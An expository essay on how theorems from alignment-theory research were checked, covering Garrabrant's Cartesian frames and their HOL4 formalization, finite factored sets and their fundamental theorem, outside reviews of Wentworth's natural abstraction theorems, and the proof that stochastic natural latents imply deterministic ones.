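So far this is an ordinary decision table, but the theory also relates tables to each other. A morphism from one frame to another is a pair of functions. One sends each option of the first agent to an option of the second, and the other sends each state of the second environment back to a state of the first. Playing any option of the first agent against the translated state must give the same world as playing the translated option against the original state. For example, a driver who can take the seaside road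 or the highway discovers a third road through the countryside. There is a morphism from the old frame to the new one, because each old option still exists and still gives the same result in each kind of weather.

Garrabrant uses this machinery to define what an agent can observe. The agent in the table can observe whether the opaque box is full if the table has a row for every plan of the form "do this if it is full and that if it is empty". The plan "take one box if full, both if empty" would need a row with $1,000,000 and $1,000, which the table lacks, so the agent can't observe the contents. Adding that row and its opposite, with $1,001,000 and $0, gives the agent four options and lets it observe the contents.

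Another of his definitions splits the frame into a part in which the box is always full and a part in which it is always empty, and requires the frame to be equivalent to the "product" of the two parts. In a product, the agent picks one option for each part and the environment decides which part applies. Two options for a full box and two for an empty one make four combinations, which are the same four rows.

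Garrabrant gives eight definitions of what it means to observe a finite partition of the worlds, and three of a subagent, an agent that is in some sense part of another, as a sales department is part of a corporation. He gives five definitions of the subagent that results when an agent commits itself to fewer options, and six of a member of a team, for whom the other members' choices are part of the environment. The definitions in each group are supposed to describe the same concept, so the theory needs a proof that they are equivalent.

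These equivalences make errors easier to spot, because a mistake in one definition would usually break its agreement with the others. They also produce awkward special cases. An agent with no options automatically satisfies the condition about plans, since it has no plans that could fail. Two of the other definitions need an extra clause to give the same answer for that agent, and someone reading quickly could easily miss that the clause is necessary.

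Garrabrant and his two coauthors note that Cartesian frames are exactly Chu spaces, which mathematicians had already studied as a generalization of matrices and other structures. General facts about morphisms therefore had readers long before 2020. The three describe their treatment of subagents as novel, so that part of the theory has less outside support.

### The formalization in HOL

Ramana Kumar formalized the Cartesian frames sequence in the HOL4 proof assistant, and the files appeared under DeepMind's name. He was unusually well qualified, having led the work that proved the rules of HOL Light sound. But he had some connection to the research program, since Garrabrant thanked him and seven others in 2021 for discussion and feedback on finite factored sets.

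Kumar's earlier result is relevant because HOL4 and HOL Light implement the same logic, according to *The OpenTheory Standard Theory Library*. The soundness of the rules therefore carries over from one program to the other, although each kernel has its own code. Both programs also descend from Robin Milner's LCF, which introduced the small-kernel design.

For a theory like this one, a machine check is most useful on the special cases. A person proving that two definitions agree may overlook the agent with no options, but HOL4 would not accept the proof until someone handled that case. A person still has to check the formal definitions, though. Every type in HOL has at least one member, so a translation that made each agent's options a type would silently exclude the agent with no options. The options have to be a set within a type instead, since a set can be empty.

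Definitions that require some further frame to exist are also hard to formalize. One definition of a subagent is of this kind, and mathematicians would let the further frame be any size. HOL can't express "there is some type such that", so whoever formalizes the definition has to choose in advance the type that the frame's options and states come from. If that type were too small, the formal definition would be narrower than Garrabrant's, and the kernel would still accept the proofs.

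Completed proof files don't show how many errors the original posts contained. If a lemma needed an additional hypothesis, the person formalizing it would add one, and the finished file would look the same as if the lemma had been right from the start.

The repository includes a warning that its proof scripts can break when HOL changes. For example, a new version of the simplifier may leave an expression in a slightly different form, so the next command in the script no longer applies. HOL4 does change substantially. The release notes of HOL4 (2024) announce a new name for the series because of a kernel change, which came with an efficient tool for computation. A broken script doesn't cast doubt on the theorem, but anyone repeating the check has to repair the script or find the old version of the prover.

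The choice of HOL4 also limits who can build on the result. *The OpenTheory Standard Theory Library* points out that HOL4, HOL Light and ProofPower each contain large formalizations that users of the other two can't access, even though all three use the same logic. One forum reader encoded an example from Garrabrant's introduction in another prover, Avalog, and suggested that Avalog might check some of the proofs, but described the attempt as very basic.

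### Splitting a set into factors

Finite factored sets are an alternative to Judea Pearl's standard approach to causal inference, in which a researcher draws a graph with variables as nodes and arrows from causes to effects, and can often infer the direction of some arrows from statistics alone. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) objects that this approach takes the list of variables for granted. He wants to start with a bare set of possible outcomes and consider every variable definable on it. Pearl's methods work badly there because many of these variables are functions of one another.

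A variable on a finite set S is a partition of S into groups of outcomes that have the same value. A factorization of S is a collection of partitions, called factors, each with more than one part, such that if you choose one part from every factor, the chosen parts always have exactly one element in common. A finite factored set is a finite set with a factorization. For example, the elements of S = {0, 1, 2, 3} can be written as the pairs of bits 00, 01, 10 and 11.

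| | Second bit is 0 | Second bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First bit is 0 | 0 | 1 |
| First bit is 1 | 2 | 3 |

The rows form the partition {{0, 1}, {2, 3}} and the columns form {{0, 2}, {1, 3}}. Each row meets each column in exactly one cell, so these two partitions factor the set. The partitions {{0, 1}, {2, 3}} and {{0}, {1, 2, 3}} do not factor it, because {2, 3} and {0} have no element in common.

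A third partition, {{0, 3}, {1, 2}}, groups the elements by whether their bits match. It factors the set when paired with either the rows or the columns, so there are three factorizations into two factors. The fourth and last is the trivial factorization, whose single factor separates all four elements.

Garrabrant computed the number of factorizations for sets of up to 25 elements, and the smaller counts are easy to check. A set of six has one trivial factorization, and each of the others corresponds to arranging the elements in a grid of two rows and three columns. There are 720 ways to fill the grid, and reordering the rows or columns doesn't change the factorization, so there are 720/(2 × 6) = 60 of these. With the trivial one, the total is 61, as he reports. He was surprised to find that the sequence was not in the *On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences*, the standard catalog, and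 he and his collaborators added it in April 2021.

### Histories and orthogonality

The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. If the two bits are the factors, the history of the first bit contains only that bit, while the history of "the bits match" contains both. Two variables are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common. A variable comes before another if its history is contained in the other's, and strictly before if the other's history is larger. The first bit is therefore strictly before "the bits match".

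This is enough to infer an order in time from facts about independence. Suppose the factors are unknown, but the first bit is orthogonal to the match and the match is not constant. The second bit and the match together determine the first bit, so every factor in the first bit's history is in the second bit's history or the match's. The first bit and the match are orthogonal, so their histories share no factors, and the first bit's history must lie entirely inside the second bit's. By the same argument, so does the match's history. Since the match is not constant, its history has at least one factor, which is in the second bit's history but not the first's. The first bit therefore comes strictly before the second. Garrabrant proves this for every factored set that could underlie the observations, including those with hidden factors.

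Conditioning is harder. Suppose an observer learns that the bits match, which leaves 00 and 11. The first factor still determines the first bit, but the factors can no longer vary independently, because combining the first bit of 00 with the second bit of 11 gives 01, which the observation excludes.

Garrabrant therefore requires a history to meet two conditions within the remaining outcomes. Its factors must determine the variable, and combining their values from one remaining outcome with the other factors' values from another must always give a remaining outcome. Given that the bits match, only the full set of factors meets both conditions, so both bits have the history {first bit, second bit} and are no longer orthogonal. Two variables X and Y are conditionally orthogonal given Z if, for every value of Z, their histories given that value are disjoint.

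### The fundamental theorem and its hardest step

According to the fundamental theorem of finite factored sets, X and Y are conditionally orthogonal given Z exactly when they are conditionally independent given Z in every probability distribution that respects the factorization. A distribution respects the factorization if the factors are independent of one another. Conditional independence means that for all values x, y and z,

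P(x and z) × P(y and z) = P(x and y and z) × P(z).

The word "every" excludes cases where variables are independent only because of particular probabilities. With two fair coins, the first coin's result is independent of whether the coins match, although the histories of these two variables overlap. This independence fails if the first coin stays fair but the second shows 0 with probability 0.51. The probability that the first coin shows 0 and the coins match is then 0.5 × 0.51 = 0.255, while the product of the separate probabilities is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

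Garrabrant's proof replaces probabilities with polynomials. In the two-bit example, a₀ and a₁ stand for the values of the first bit, and b₀ and b₁ for those of the second. Each outcome becomes a product, such as a₀b₁ for 01, and each event becomes the sum of its outcomes' products. The whole set gives a₀b₀ + a₀b₁ + a₁b₀ + a₁b₁, which splits into (a₀ + a₁)(b₀ + b₁), but the event that the bits match gives a₀b₀ + a₁b₁, which can't be split. In general, an event's polynomial splits into irreducible pieces, each belonging to a block of factors that the event makes dependent on one another.

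If X and Y are independent given Z in every allowed distribution, the equation above holds for all positive values of the letters. Two polynomials that agree on all positive inputs are identical, so the two sides of the equation are the same polynomial. The polynomial of z therefore divides the product of the polynomials of "x and z" and "y and z", for every x and y.

The hardest step is getting from this divisibility back to disjoint histories. Suppose some factor belongs to the histories of both X and Y given z. That factor lies in a block that z ties together, and the block has an irreducible polynomial p. Irreducible polynomials behave like prime numbers, so if p divides a product, it divides one of the terms. So p must divide the polynomial of "x and z" for every x, or the polynomial of "y and z" for every y. Otherwise, for some x and y, p would divide neither polynomial, even though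 it has to divide their product.

Suppose that it works for every x. Then learning the value of X doesn't further restrict the factors in the block, since they still range over everything z allows. The factors outside the block must therefore determine X by themselves, and X's history can't include any factor from the block. This contradicts the assumption that the history contained one.

To apply the test to the two-bit example, let z be the event that the bits match, and let x and y be the events that the first and second bits are 0. "x and z" and "y and z" both have the polynomial a₀b₀, and z has the polynomial a₀b₀ + a₁b₁. Since a₀b₀ + a₁b₁ does not divide a₀b₀ × a₀b₀, the bits are not orthogonal given a match, which agrees with the result from the histories.

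### Early readers and a second proof

Garrabrant introduced the theory in the forum sequence and in a talk at the Topos Institute, a mathematics research institute. The eight people he thanked for discussion and feedback included Alexander Appel, who wrote most of the infra-Bayesian proofs, and Sam Eisenstat of MIRI, a later co-author. An acknowledgment doesn't show whether someone read a proof or only discussed an idea, and an audience at a talk can judge only the outline of an argument. There is much better evidence than this that the theorem is correct.

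Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored space models*, restate the theory in more conventional language and give a different proof of the theorem. They credit Garrabrant with the first proof and Matthias Mayer with the new one, which they call "more elegant". Leon Lang developed the exposition of Mayer's proof, Magdalena Wache wrote most of the paper, and Holger Dell gave feedback and edited it in detail.

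Mayer's proof asks which factors matter. A factor is irrelevant to an event A, given another event C, if changing the distribution of that factor alone never changes the probability of A given C. Suppose A and B are independent given C in every allowed distribution, and take two distributions P and Q that differ only in one factor. Their average also respects the factorization, so A and B are independent given C under P, under Q and under the average. Writing out the three equations and canceling terms leaves

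[P(A given C) − Q(A given C)] × [Q(B given C) − P(B given C)] = 0.

One of the brackets must be zero, so this change can't affect both A and B. To rule out that one change to a factor affects A while a different change to the same factor affects B, the proof moves gradually from one pair of distributions to another. The difference it tracks along the way is a polynomial with infinitely many zeros, so it is zero everywhere. Each factor is therefore irrelevant to A or to B.

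It remains to show that the relevant factors are exactly those in the history. One direction is easy. The paper calls the other direction, that every factor in the history can make a difference, "much more difficult". The proof needs a series of lemmas to show that the relevant factors can be mixed freely with the rest inside C.

Mayer re-derives the theorem without splitting a polynomial into irreducible pieces, which was the central idea of the 2021 proof, so an error in that part of Garrabrant's reasoning would not carry over. Both proofs do use the standard algebraic fact that a polynomial with too many zeros is identically zero. The new proof doesn't establish each lemma of the old one, but someone who only wants to use the theorem doesn't need it to.

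Mayer is an independent checker of the proof, since he neither wrote the original nor relied on its central argument. He is less independent as a judge of the definitions, which he took from Garrabrant and reformulated. Mayer, Garrabrant, Wache and Eisenstat all list MIRI as an affiliation, and MIRI funded the 2021 paper. Lang and Dell work elsewhere, at universities, which makes their involvement valuable, but they joined as co-authors, not as referees who could recommend rejection. Co-authors have a reason to look for errors before publication but less reason to conclude that the whole approach is misguided.

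Readers can test the definitions against an outside standard, Pearl's graphs, in which a rule called d-separation is used to read conditional independence off the arrows. Garrabrant and colleagues show how to turn any graph into a factored set in which orthogonality agrees with d-separation. They derive this agreement from their own theorem and the classical one, so it doesn't test the new theorem separately. But they note that a direct proof is possible, and small cases are easy to do by hand.

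In a chain of three binary variables, A affects B and B affects C. The factors are the value of A, the value B would take for each value of A, and the value C would take for each value of B. Given that B is 0, the history of A consists of A and the two factors for B, while the history of C contains only the factor that gives C's value when B is 0. These histories are disjoint, so A and C are orthogonal given B, as d-separation also implies.

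### Slips that remain in the papers

The 2021 paper contains a small error in the part about conditioning. To prove some basic properties of histories, Garrabrant cites an earlier proposition as showing that a set of factors meets his requirements whenever it determines the variable. The proposition also requires the set to pass the mixing test. This matters in the example of two matching bits, where the first factor determines the first bit but fails the test. The properties are still true. Whether a set passes the mixing test depends only on its factors and the remaining outcomes, so the proofs still work when the missing condition is added.

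*Factored space models* has a mistake in its illustration of coincidental independence. It observes that a fair coin is independent of whether it matches another fair coin, then claims that the independence disappears if the first coin shows 0 with probability 0.51. In fact, the independence remains. The first coin shows 0 and matches the second with probability 0.51 × 0.5 = 0.255, which equals the probability that the first coin shows 0 (0.51) times the probability that the coins match (still 0.5). The second coin has to be biased to break the independence, as in the calculation above.

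One of the paper's lemmas is also false as written. It states that converting a graph into factors gives a one-to-one correspondence between distributions on the graph and distributions on the factors. This fails, for example, when A affects B and A is certain to be 0. The factor for B's value when A is 1 is then never used, so it can have any distribution without changing the distribution of A and B. Infinitely many distributions on the factors therefore correspond to one on the graph. The proof goes wrong where it conditions on values of A without requiring them to have positive probability. A later example in the paper allows any distribution but similarly fails if one outcome is certain.

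The lemma is easy to repair because its applications need only a weaker claim, which is true: every distribution on the graph comes from at least one distribution on the factors. The proof of the main theorem uses neither the lemma nor the coin example. But six people co-authored a paper with a claim about coins that takes a minute of arithmetic to refute. Having several co-authors is therefore good evidence that someone examined the central theorem, to which two of them made a specific contribution, but much weaker evidence that anyone examined the examples and supporting lemmas.

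### Infinite sets and formalization

Garrabrant left infinite factored sets for later work, saying he suspected the theory was both interesting and important. *Factored space models* also assumes a finite set of outcomes, so it leaves the infinite case open, but it does strengthen the finite theorem. Conditional independence no longer has to hold in every allowed distribution, only throughout one region of them, however small. An independence without a structural cause therefore disappears under some arbitrarily small change in the factors' distributions, which helps with inference from data.

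With infinitely many factors, even the definition of history fails. In an infinite series of coin tosses, the tosses after any given point determine whether heads comes up only finitely many times, because changing the earlier tosses can't change the answer. No toss belongs to every such set of later tosses, and the empty set doesn't determine the answer. The answer therefore has no history, because there is no smallest set of factors that determines it.

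If the number of factors is finite and each can take infinitely many values, histories still exist, but the polynomials in Garrabrant's proofs would need infinitely many terms. Also, if Z varies continuously, each of its values may have probability zero. Both sides of the equation for conditional independence are then zero, so the equation holds for any X and Y. An infinite version needs a different definition of conditional independence before anyone can try to prove it.

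Neither paper reports a machine-checked proof, although the finite theorem would suit one better than most results in alignment theory. It involves only finite sets, finite sums and standard facts about polynomials, all of which Lean's mathematical library covers. Mayer's version looks easier to translate because it needs only polynomials in one variable. Formalizing the whole paper would have exposed the false lemma, because Lean defines division by zero as zero and the step that conditions on an impossible value of A would have failed. It would have caught the claim about the biased coin only if someone had chosen to include that example, which appears in an informal remark.

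## Outside reviews of the natural abstraction theorems in 2023

Starting in 2021, John Wentworth posted theorems to support his program on natural abstractions, the high-level concepts that very different minds should share. Most came with proof sketches rather than full proofs. Two outside reviews appeared in March 2023, twelve days apart. In *Natural Abstractions*, Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan (2023) rewrote two of the proofs and criticized the program at length. Nate Soares of MIRI then published a review, which he described as rough and incomplete, that mainly faulted Wentworth for placing too much weight on his own results.

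Reviewers made three kinds of criticism of the theorems in Wentworth's work. One is that the proof is wrong, in which case the theorem may also be false. Another is that the theorem is true only under assumptions Wentworth left out. The third is that the theorem is true but doesn't support the conclusion he drew from it.

The reviews took a lot of effort, though nobody reports the total hours. Jenner wrote most of the joint review, Chan proved one theorem, and Lang proved another while in a training program for alignment researchers. They met Wentworth to check that they had understood him and showed him a draft. By their account, the two theorems had been public for about a year and a half before anyone fully formalized them, meaning with a complete written proof, not a machine-checked one. Soares questioned Wentworth throughout a trip they took together, which airline problems extended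 to about 36 hours, and continued online. Soares left his draft unfinished for most of a year, then published it as it was.

### The telephone theorem and its repair

Wentworth's telephone theorem concerns any chain of variables X₀ → X₁ → X₂ → … in which each variable depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor. In the children's game of telephone, for instance, each player whispers to the next whatever the previous player seemed to say. Wentworth's examples include the heat of a toaster passing outward through layers of air.

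Suppose each message has two bits. The players always copy the first bit correctly, but they flip the second bit one time in ten. After n steps the second bit is right with probability (1 + 0.8ⁿ)/2, which is 90% after one step, 66% after five and less than 51% after twenty. A player far down the line knows the first bit and almost nothing about the second.

In general, let f_t(X_t) = P(X₀ | X_t), the probabilities that someone who sees only message t should assign to the original. The theorem says first that f_t(X_t) contains all the information in X_t about X₀, which is nearly true by definition, and second that f_t(X_t) converges in probability to a limit as t grows. In the example, the limit is certainty about the first bit and even odds on the second.

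Wentworth's proof of the second part covered only two messages that contain exactly the same information about X₀. But in the example, the second bit loses a little information at every step, forever. A reader pointed out this gap under the original post. The repair in the joint review takes four steps.

1. The mutual information I(X₀; X_t) measures how much seeing X_t reduces uncertainty about X₀. It cannot rise along the chain, since no player knows more than the one before, and it cannot fall below zero. So it approaches a limit, and for any small ε there is a point after which it never falls by as much as ε again, however many steps follow.
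2. Take any t beyond that point and any later message t + k. By the chain rule for information, I(X₀; X_t) − I(X₀; X_{t+k}) = I(X₀; X_t | X_{t+k}). The right-hand side is what X_t would add for someone who already knows X_{t+k}, and it is therefore less than ε.
3. This quantity is also the average KL divergence between f_t(X_t) and f_{t+k}(X_{t+k}). KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another.
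4. KL divergence does not behave like an ordinary distance, so the proof converts it into one, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A standard inequality keeps the average of this distance below √(ε/2). Because the bound holds for every k at once, the sequence has a limit.

The first step requires the mutual information to be finite from some point on. The review's sketch omits this condition, which can fail for continuous variables, but the theorem holds without it. Given X_t, later messages add nothing about X₀, so f_t(X_t) is also the best estimate from X_t and all the messages after it. This evidence can only shrink as t grows, and a textbook theorem (Lévy's downward theorem) guarantees that estimates from shrinking evidence converge. Because the two proofs use such different methods, the result is about as safe as anything in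 this literature.

### What the telephone theorem does not show

Wentworth went beyond convergence and cited the theorem as showing that distant parts of a large system interact only through a relatively low-dimensional summary, meaning one made up of few numbers. The reviewers replied that the theorem contains nothing about the size of the summary. If every player copies a thousand-bit message perfectly, the theorem still holds, and the summary is the full thousand bits.

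Wentworth made the claim again in *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, calling it "basically proven" if the proofs in that post held up, though he acknowledged there that he had not yet addressed the dimension of the summary. Jenner and colleagues objected that low dimension was the whole content of the claim. Wentworth conceded the point and said he had been "a bit overexcited". He had assumed from physics that information surviving over long distances would be low-dimensional, and he now thought this was arguably false in general.

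The reviewers also warned about Wentworth's summary of the theorem, that only exact equalities between neighboring layers can carry information far. His own example shows why this is misleading. Someone cuts two pieces of string to match an original, discards the original, cuts two new pieces to match each of those, and so on, with an independent error of about 1 mm in every cut. The average length in one layer never exactly equals the average in the next. But each layer has twice as many strings as the last, so the errors in the average add up to only about 1 mm however long the process runs, and the average still indicates the original length. Wentworth had discussed this exception in the original post but left it out of a later project update, where some readers would have learned of the theorem.

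### When a small summary suffices

To estimate a coin's bias from a thousand tosses, you need only the number of heads. A summary G(X) that keeps everything the data X reveal about a parameter Θ is called a sufficient statistic, and it satisfies P(Θ | X) = P(Θ | G(X)). The Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem, from the 1930s, concerns independent draws from a single distribution. It states that a summary can stay the same size as the data grow only if the distribution belongs to the exponential family:

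P(x₁, …, xₙ | Θ) = (1/Z(Θ)) · exp[ f(Θ) · Σ g(xᵢ) ] · Π h(xᵢ).

Here Z(Θ) makes the probabilities add up to one, and the only other term containing the parameter depends on the data only through the sum of the g(xᵢ). For a normal distribution, g(x) is the pair (x, x²), so the sum of the observations and the sum of their squares contain all the information in the sample about the mean and variance.

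In *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois*, Wentworth dropped the requirement that the variables be independent and identically distributed. Suppose a summary of D numbers keeps all the information that n variables carry about Θ. If the variables are independent given Θ, all but at most D of them must fit the exponential form. If instead each variable interacts directly with at most k others, fewer than k²D can be exceptions. For a simple computing circuit k is 6, so a ten-number summary allows fewer than 360 exceptions, which would hardly matter among a million variables.

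Commenters found two missing assumptions. One commenter gave a counterexample, the uniform distribution between 0 and an unknown θ. The largest observation is a sufficient statistic for any number of observations, but the distribution is not in the exponential family. One missing assumption is therefore that the range of possible values does not depend on the parameter. *KPD is a weak obstruction*, another forum post, includes this condition in its statement of the classical theorem. Wentworth's proof takes the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, which is undefined where one of them is zero.

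Another commenter asked what "dimension" meant, since two numbers can be packed into one by alternating their digits. If that were allowed, a single number could summarize any data set and the theorem would be false. Wentworth replied that he had assumed the functions were differentiable, and that the assumption was in a companion post, *The Additive Summary Equation*. His example for the normal distribution also has a sign error that would center a curve with mean 5 on −5.

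Lang's version of the theorem requires every factor of the distribution to be positive, which rules out the uniform counterexample. It also covers networks without arrows, an extension the reviewers call an easy consequence of Wentworth's method. But Jenner and colleagues describe the statement in their main text as "almost formal", with some regularity conditions still to clarify. The verdict is that the theorem is true but needs more assumptions than Wentworth stated.

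Soares accepted the theorem but objected to how Wentworth used it. Wentworth expected most abstractions to have the exponential form, because low-dimensional summaries seem to be common. Soares answered that the theorem assumed a small summary existed, which was what a theory of abstraction had to explain. Wentworth suggested that it would be enough for the parameter Θ to be small. Soares disagreed, and the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, shows that he was right. A single number fixes its center, but no summary much shorter than the full list of observations keeps all the information the data contain about that number. Wentworth agreed that this was "a great big gap in the current theorems" and admitted that he kept forgetting to distinguish the parameter from the summary.

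### A proof that failed

*Abstractions as Redundant Information* proposed a new definition of what survives: the information that remains when variables are redrawn one at a time, indefinitely, each given the values of all the others. If the variables are the motions of small patches of a spinning gear, the gear's speed survives because it can always be inferred from the other patches, while the jitter of individual atoms does not. Wentworth's first theorem about this process stated that it preserves locality, meaning that if variables interact only with their neighbors, they still do after you take the surviving information into account.

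Wentworth had warned that he was aiming for "physics-level rigor" and expected subtle errors. He hoped that a mathematician would clean up the limits, but none did. By the time of the review, he had himself found that the proof sketch was incorrect, and he told Jenner and colleagues that the theorem might be false. He had planned to use the theorem to show that abstractions have the exponential form, and had mentioned a proof of this larger result in a 2022 update. He now thought there was an 80% chance that the larger result was wrong.

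The reviewers report the failure but don't say where it occurs. An invented example with five clocks shows that the locality theorem is indeed false. A 12-hour clock hangs in the middle, with two 24-hour clocks to its left and two to its right. All show whole hours. The clocks in each pair are always within an hour of each other, and each is within an hour of the middle clock, which doesn't distinguish morning from afternoon. All combinations of readings that meet these conditions are equally likely. The left and right pairs are linked only through the middle clock. When it shows 3, each pair is near either 3:00 or 15:00, independently of the other pair.

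If the clocks are redrawn one at a time, a 24-hour clock cannot jump twelve hours, because the other clock in its pair constrains it, but all five can drift around the dial together. Eventually the only information left about the original times is whether the two pairs were in the same half of the day. This survives because both pairs pass noon and midnight together. Someone who has this information and can see the middle clock can work out the right pair's half of the day from the left pair's. The two sides are therefore no longer independent given the middle clock, which is their only link, so locality has failed.

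The sketch goes wrong at its last step, which cites the Hammersley-Clifford theorem. That theorem requires every combination of values to have positive probability, but in a finite system, information can survive endless redrawing only if some combinations are impossible. Wentworth had infinite systems in mind, but adding infinitely many unrelated coins to the room would not fix his theorem.

### Infinite theorems and finite windows

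Soares concentrated on a related theorem that does not mention locality. It concerns an infinite list of variables and F, all the information that survives when any single variable is redrawn. The theorem states that, for someone who knows F, the amount that variables further along the list reveal about any fixed feature of the system approaches zero. Soares first found a counterexample that repeated the same variable, and Wentworth explained that the variables had to be distinct.

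Soares did not doubt the theorem with that condition, and the central step of a proof is short. Suppose you can work out some fact from F and the later variables, no matter how far along the list you start. Redrawing any one variable leaves the fact unchanged, since you can always start beyond that variable, so F already includes the fact. The theorem also implies Wentworth's main conclusion about distant parts of a system, which his post had based on the false locality theorem.

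Soares objected that the theorem applies only to infinitely many variables, when he wanted a theory of everyday concepts such as windows: "There are only finitely many windows!" Another example from *Abstractions as Redundant Information* shows how much this matters. Someone measures a stick many times, with an independent error of about 1 mm each time. In each round, they redraw the stick's length given the measurements, then redraw all the measurements given the length. With 10,000 measurements, their average drifts by about 0.14 mm in 100 rounds but by about 14 mm in a million. The average would never drift if there were infinitely many measurements, but with any finite number it eventually loses the original length. A useful theorem would have to state how long the information lasts, which the infinite version cannot do.

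Wentworth agreed with both reviews on this point. He said that finite approximations were clearly the right approach, that he had been working on them for a couple of months, and that he had underestimated how hard they would be. He did not concede Jenner and colleagues' objection that the definitions depend on how one chooses the variables. For example, if two particles are always on the same side of a line, their positions share that information. But physicists can equally well describe the pair by its center of mass and the separation between the particles, and then the redundancy disappears. Wentworth answered that physical interactions are local, which gives a strongly preferred way to divide up the world. The reviewers remained doubtful because the center of mass is an ordinary description.

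They also disagreed about how formal the work should have been. Wentworth preferred to add formality only once he knew which kind was right, and thought that academic incentives push people to make work defensible rather than to find the truth. Jenner and colleagues argued that a critic has to refute every reading of a vague claim, but needs only one counterexample to refute a precise one. Their argument is the stronger one when it comes to checking. Wentworth stated the locality theorem clearly enough for a counterexample with five clocks to refute it, but no similar test could settle whether a claim was "basically proven".

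Soares charitably interpreted Wentworth's theorems as meant only to be suggestive. Wentworth rejected this interpretation when he saw the draft, but one commenter who spoke with him regularly had always understood the mathematics as tentative and did not feel misled.

Two months after the reviews, in *The Lightcone Theorem* (2023), Wentworth proposed a replacement for the telephone theorem as the foundation of his program, crediting David Lorell as a sounding board. He and Lorell next developed natural latents, whose definition allows for approximation in finite systems. One of the three reviewers later stood by the criticisms but was unsure how useful the review had been, partly because people were discussing natural abstractions much less by then.

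## The natural latents theorem of 2025 and the flaw found in it

Wentworth and Lorell had two definitions of natural latents, one loose and one strict. At first they could not prove that if a latent satisfies the loose definition, another latent satisfies the strict one about as well. They published a proof on August 22, 2025. About eight weeks later, two readers who had hoped to tighten its bound showed that a theorem it relied on was false.

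### Two kinds of natural latent

Let X and Y be two observables and L a latent. The conditional entropy H(L | X) is the uncertainty about L that remains for someone who knows X. The conditional mutual information I(X; Y | L) is the amount that X reveals about Y to someone who already knows L. A latent is a stochastic natural latent if three quantities are all small:

I(X; Y | L), I(L; X | Y) and I(L; Y | X).

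The first, the mediation error, is zero when X and Y are independent given L. The other two, the redundancy errors, are zero when someone who knows either observable would learn nothing more about L from the other.

A deterministic natural latent has to meet a stricter form of redundancy. The quantities that must be small are

I(X; Y | L), H(L | X) and H(L | Y),

so each observable by itself nearly settles the value of L. Every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one, because X cannot reveal more about L than the uncertainty that Y left.

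The usual example, from *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, is a biased die rolled 1000 times and then another 1000 times. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, and either batch is enough to estimate the bias to reasonable precision. Neither batch is enough to determine the bias to ten decimal places, but if you round it too coarsely, the batches share information about the bias that the rounded number leaves out. Even this textbook case satisfies the conditions only approximately, so a theorem that covered only exact natural latents would be of little use.

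Adding a coin toss to the rounded bias gives a latent that is stochastic but not deterministic. The toss is independent of the die, so the three stochastic errors stay the same. But the result of the toss can't be inferred from either batch of rolls, so H(L | X) and H(L | Y) each rise by one bit.

In this case, discarding the coin toss solves the problem. A similar fix always works when the stochastic errors are exactly zero. The possible pairs of X and Y then fall into separate blocks, with X and Y independent inside each block, and the label of the block is a deterministic natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that this also holds approximately, so that if some latent has stochastic errors of at most ε, another has deterministic errors of at most a modest constant times ε.

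They wanted this because each definition has an advantage the other lacks. Deterministic natural latents are nearly unique, since any two of them almost determine each other, and this makes them good candidates for concepts that different minds share. Stochastic ones are easier to find in data, because one only has to look for three measured variables, each of which makes the other two independent. If the conjecture were true, finding a stochastic natural latent would show that a deterministic one also exists. In April 2025 the pair had offered a bounty for a proof, and they then spent most of the next four months working on the problem themselves.

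### Resample, optimize, merge

The proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* begins by replacing L with a new latent L′, sampled from the distribution of L given Y. Since L′ depends on X only through Y, the error I(L′; X | Y) is exactly zero. The other two errors may grow, and the proof needs a guarantee that they do not grow much.

Wentworth and Lorell had published that guarantee the day before, in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025). According to this theorem, if both redundancy errors of L are at most ε, then I(L′; Y | X) is at most 9ε. The theorem also bounds the mediation error by 9ε. After resampling, the joint distribution is P(Y) · P(X | Y) · P(L | Y), which is symmetric in X and L. Keeping L and redrawing X from Y would have given the same distribution, so the theorem applies with X as the latent.

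Next, the proof picks a Pareto-optimal latent, meaning one for which no error can fall unless another rises. It picks one that is at least as good as L′ on all three errors, so one of its errors is still zero. At an optimum, no tiny change in the probabilities helps, which gives an equation for every combination of values. The proof then takes two values of the latent that are both possible for the same value of Y and subtracts their equations. Because of the zero error, one side of the result depends only on Y and the other only on X, so both sides must be constant. The two latent values therefore imply the same distribution for X, and their relative odds are the same for every value of Y that allows both, so there is no more use in distinguishing them than in recording the coin toss.

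The last move is to merge all such values, which makes none of the errors worse. Each value of Y is then compatible with only one value of the latent, so H(L | Y) is zero. Also,

I(L; Y | X) = H(L | X) − H(L | X, Y) = H(L | X),

because the last term vanishes once Y settles L. The remaining stochastic error has become the deterministic one, and it is at most 9ε.

The argument does not work without the resampling step. When a reader asked in the comments on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* how the authors had thought of using Pareto optimality, they replied that this step was "load bearing". When they optimized latents numerically without it, the results often lacked the structure that makes merging possible. They had spotted that structure by assuming that one error was zero, which they wrongly believed they had proved they could do without loss of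 generality. The theorem of August 21 therefore filled a gap they thought they had already closed.

### Where the factor of 9 came from

Each redundancy error is an average KL divergence. For instance, I(L; Y | X) measures how far the distribution of L given both observables is, on average, from its distribution given X alone. Resampling chains several of these comparisons together. KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so the divergence across two steps can be large even when the divergence at each step is small. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* avoids this problem in three steps.

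1. Shrink the errors. Replace L with a variable that equals L with probability p and is otherwise a blank. A blank carries no information, so every error becomes exactly p times what it was. If some distribution broke the factor of 9, a shrunken copy would break it too, however small p is. It is therefore enough to prove the theorem for tiny errors.
2. Replace KL divergence with a real distance. For two distributions that are close together, KL(P‖Q) is about 2 Σ (√P − √Q)², which is twice the square of an ordinary straight-line distance between the lists of square roots.
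3. Add up the sides. In this geometry, the distribution of L given Y lies on average within √(ε/2) of its distribution given both observables. That lies within √(ε/2) of the distribution given X, which in turn lies within √(ε/2) of the resampled latent's distribution given X. The whole path is at most 3√(ε/2) long. Squaring this and doubling it gives 9ε.

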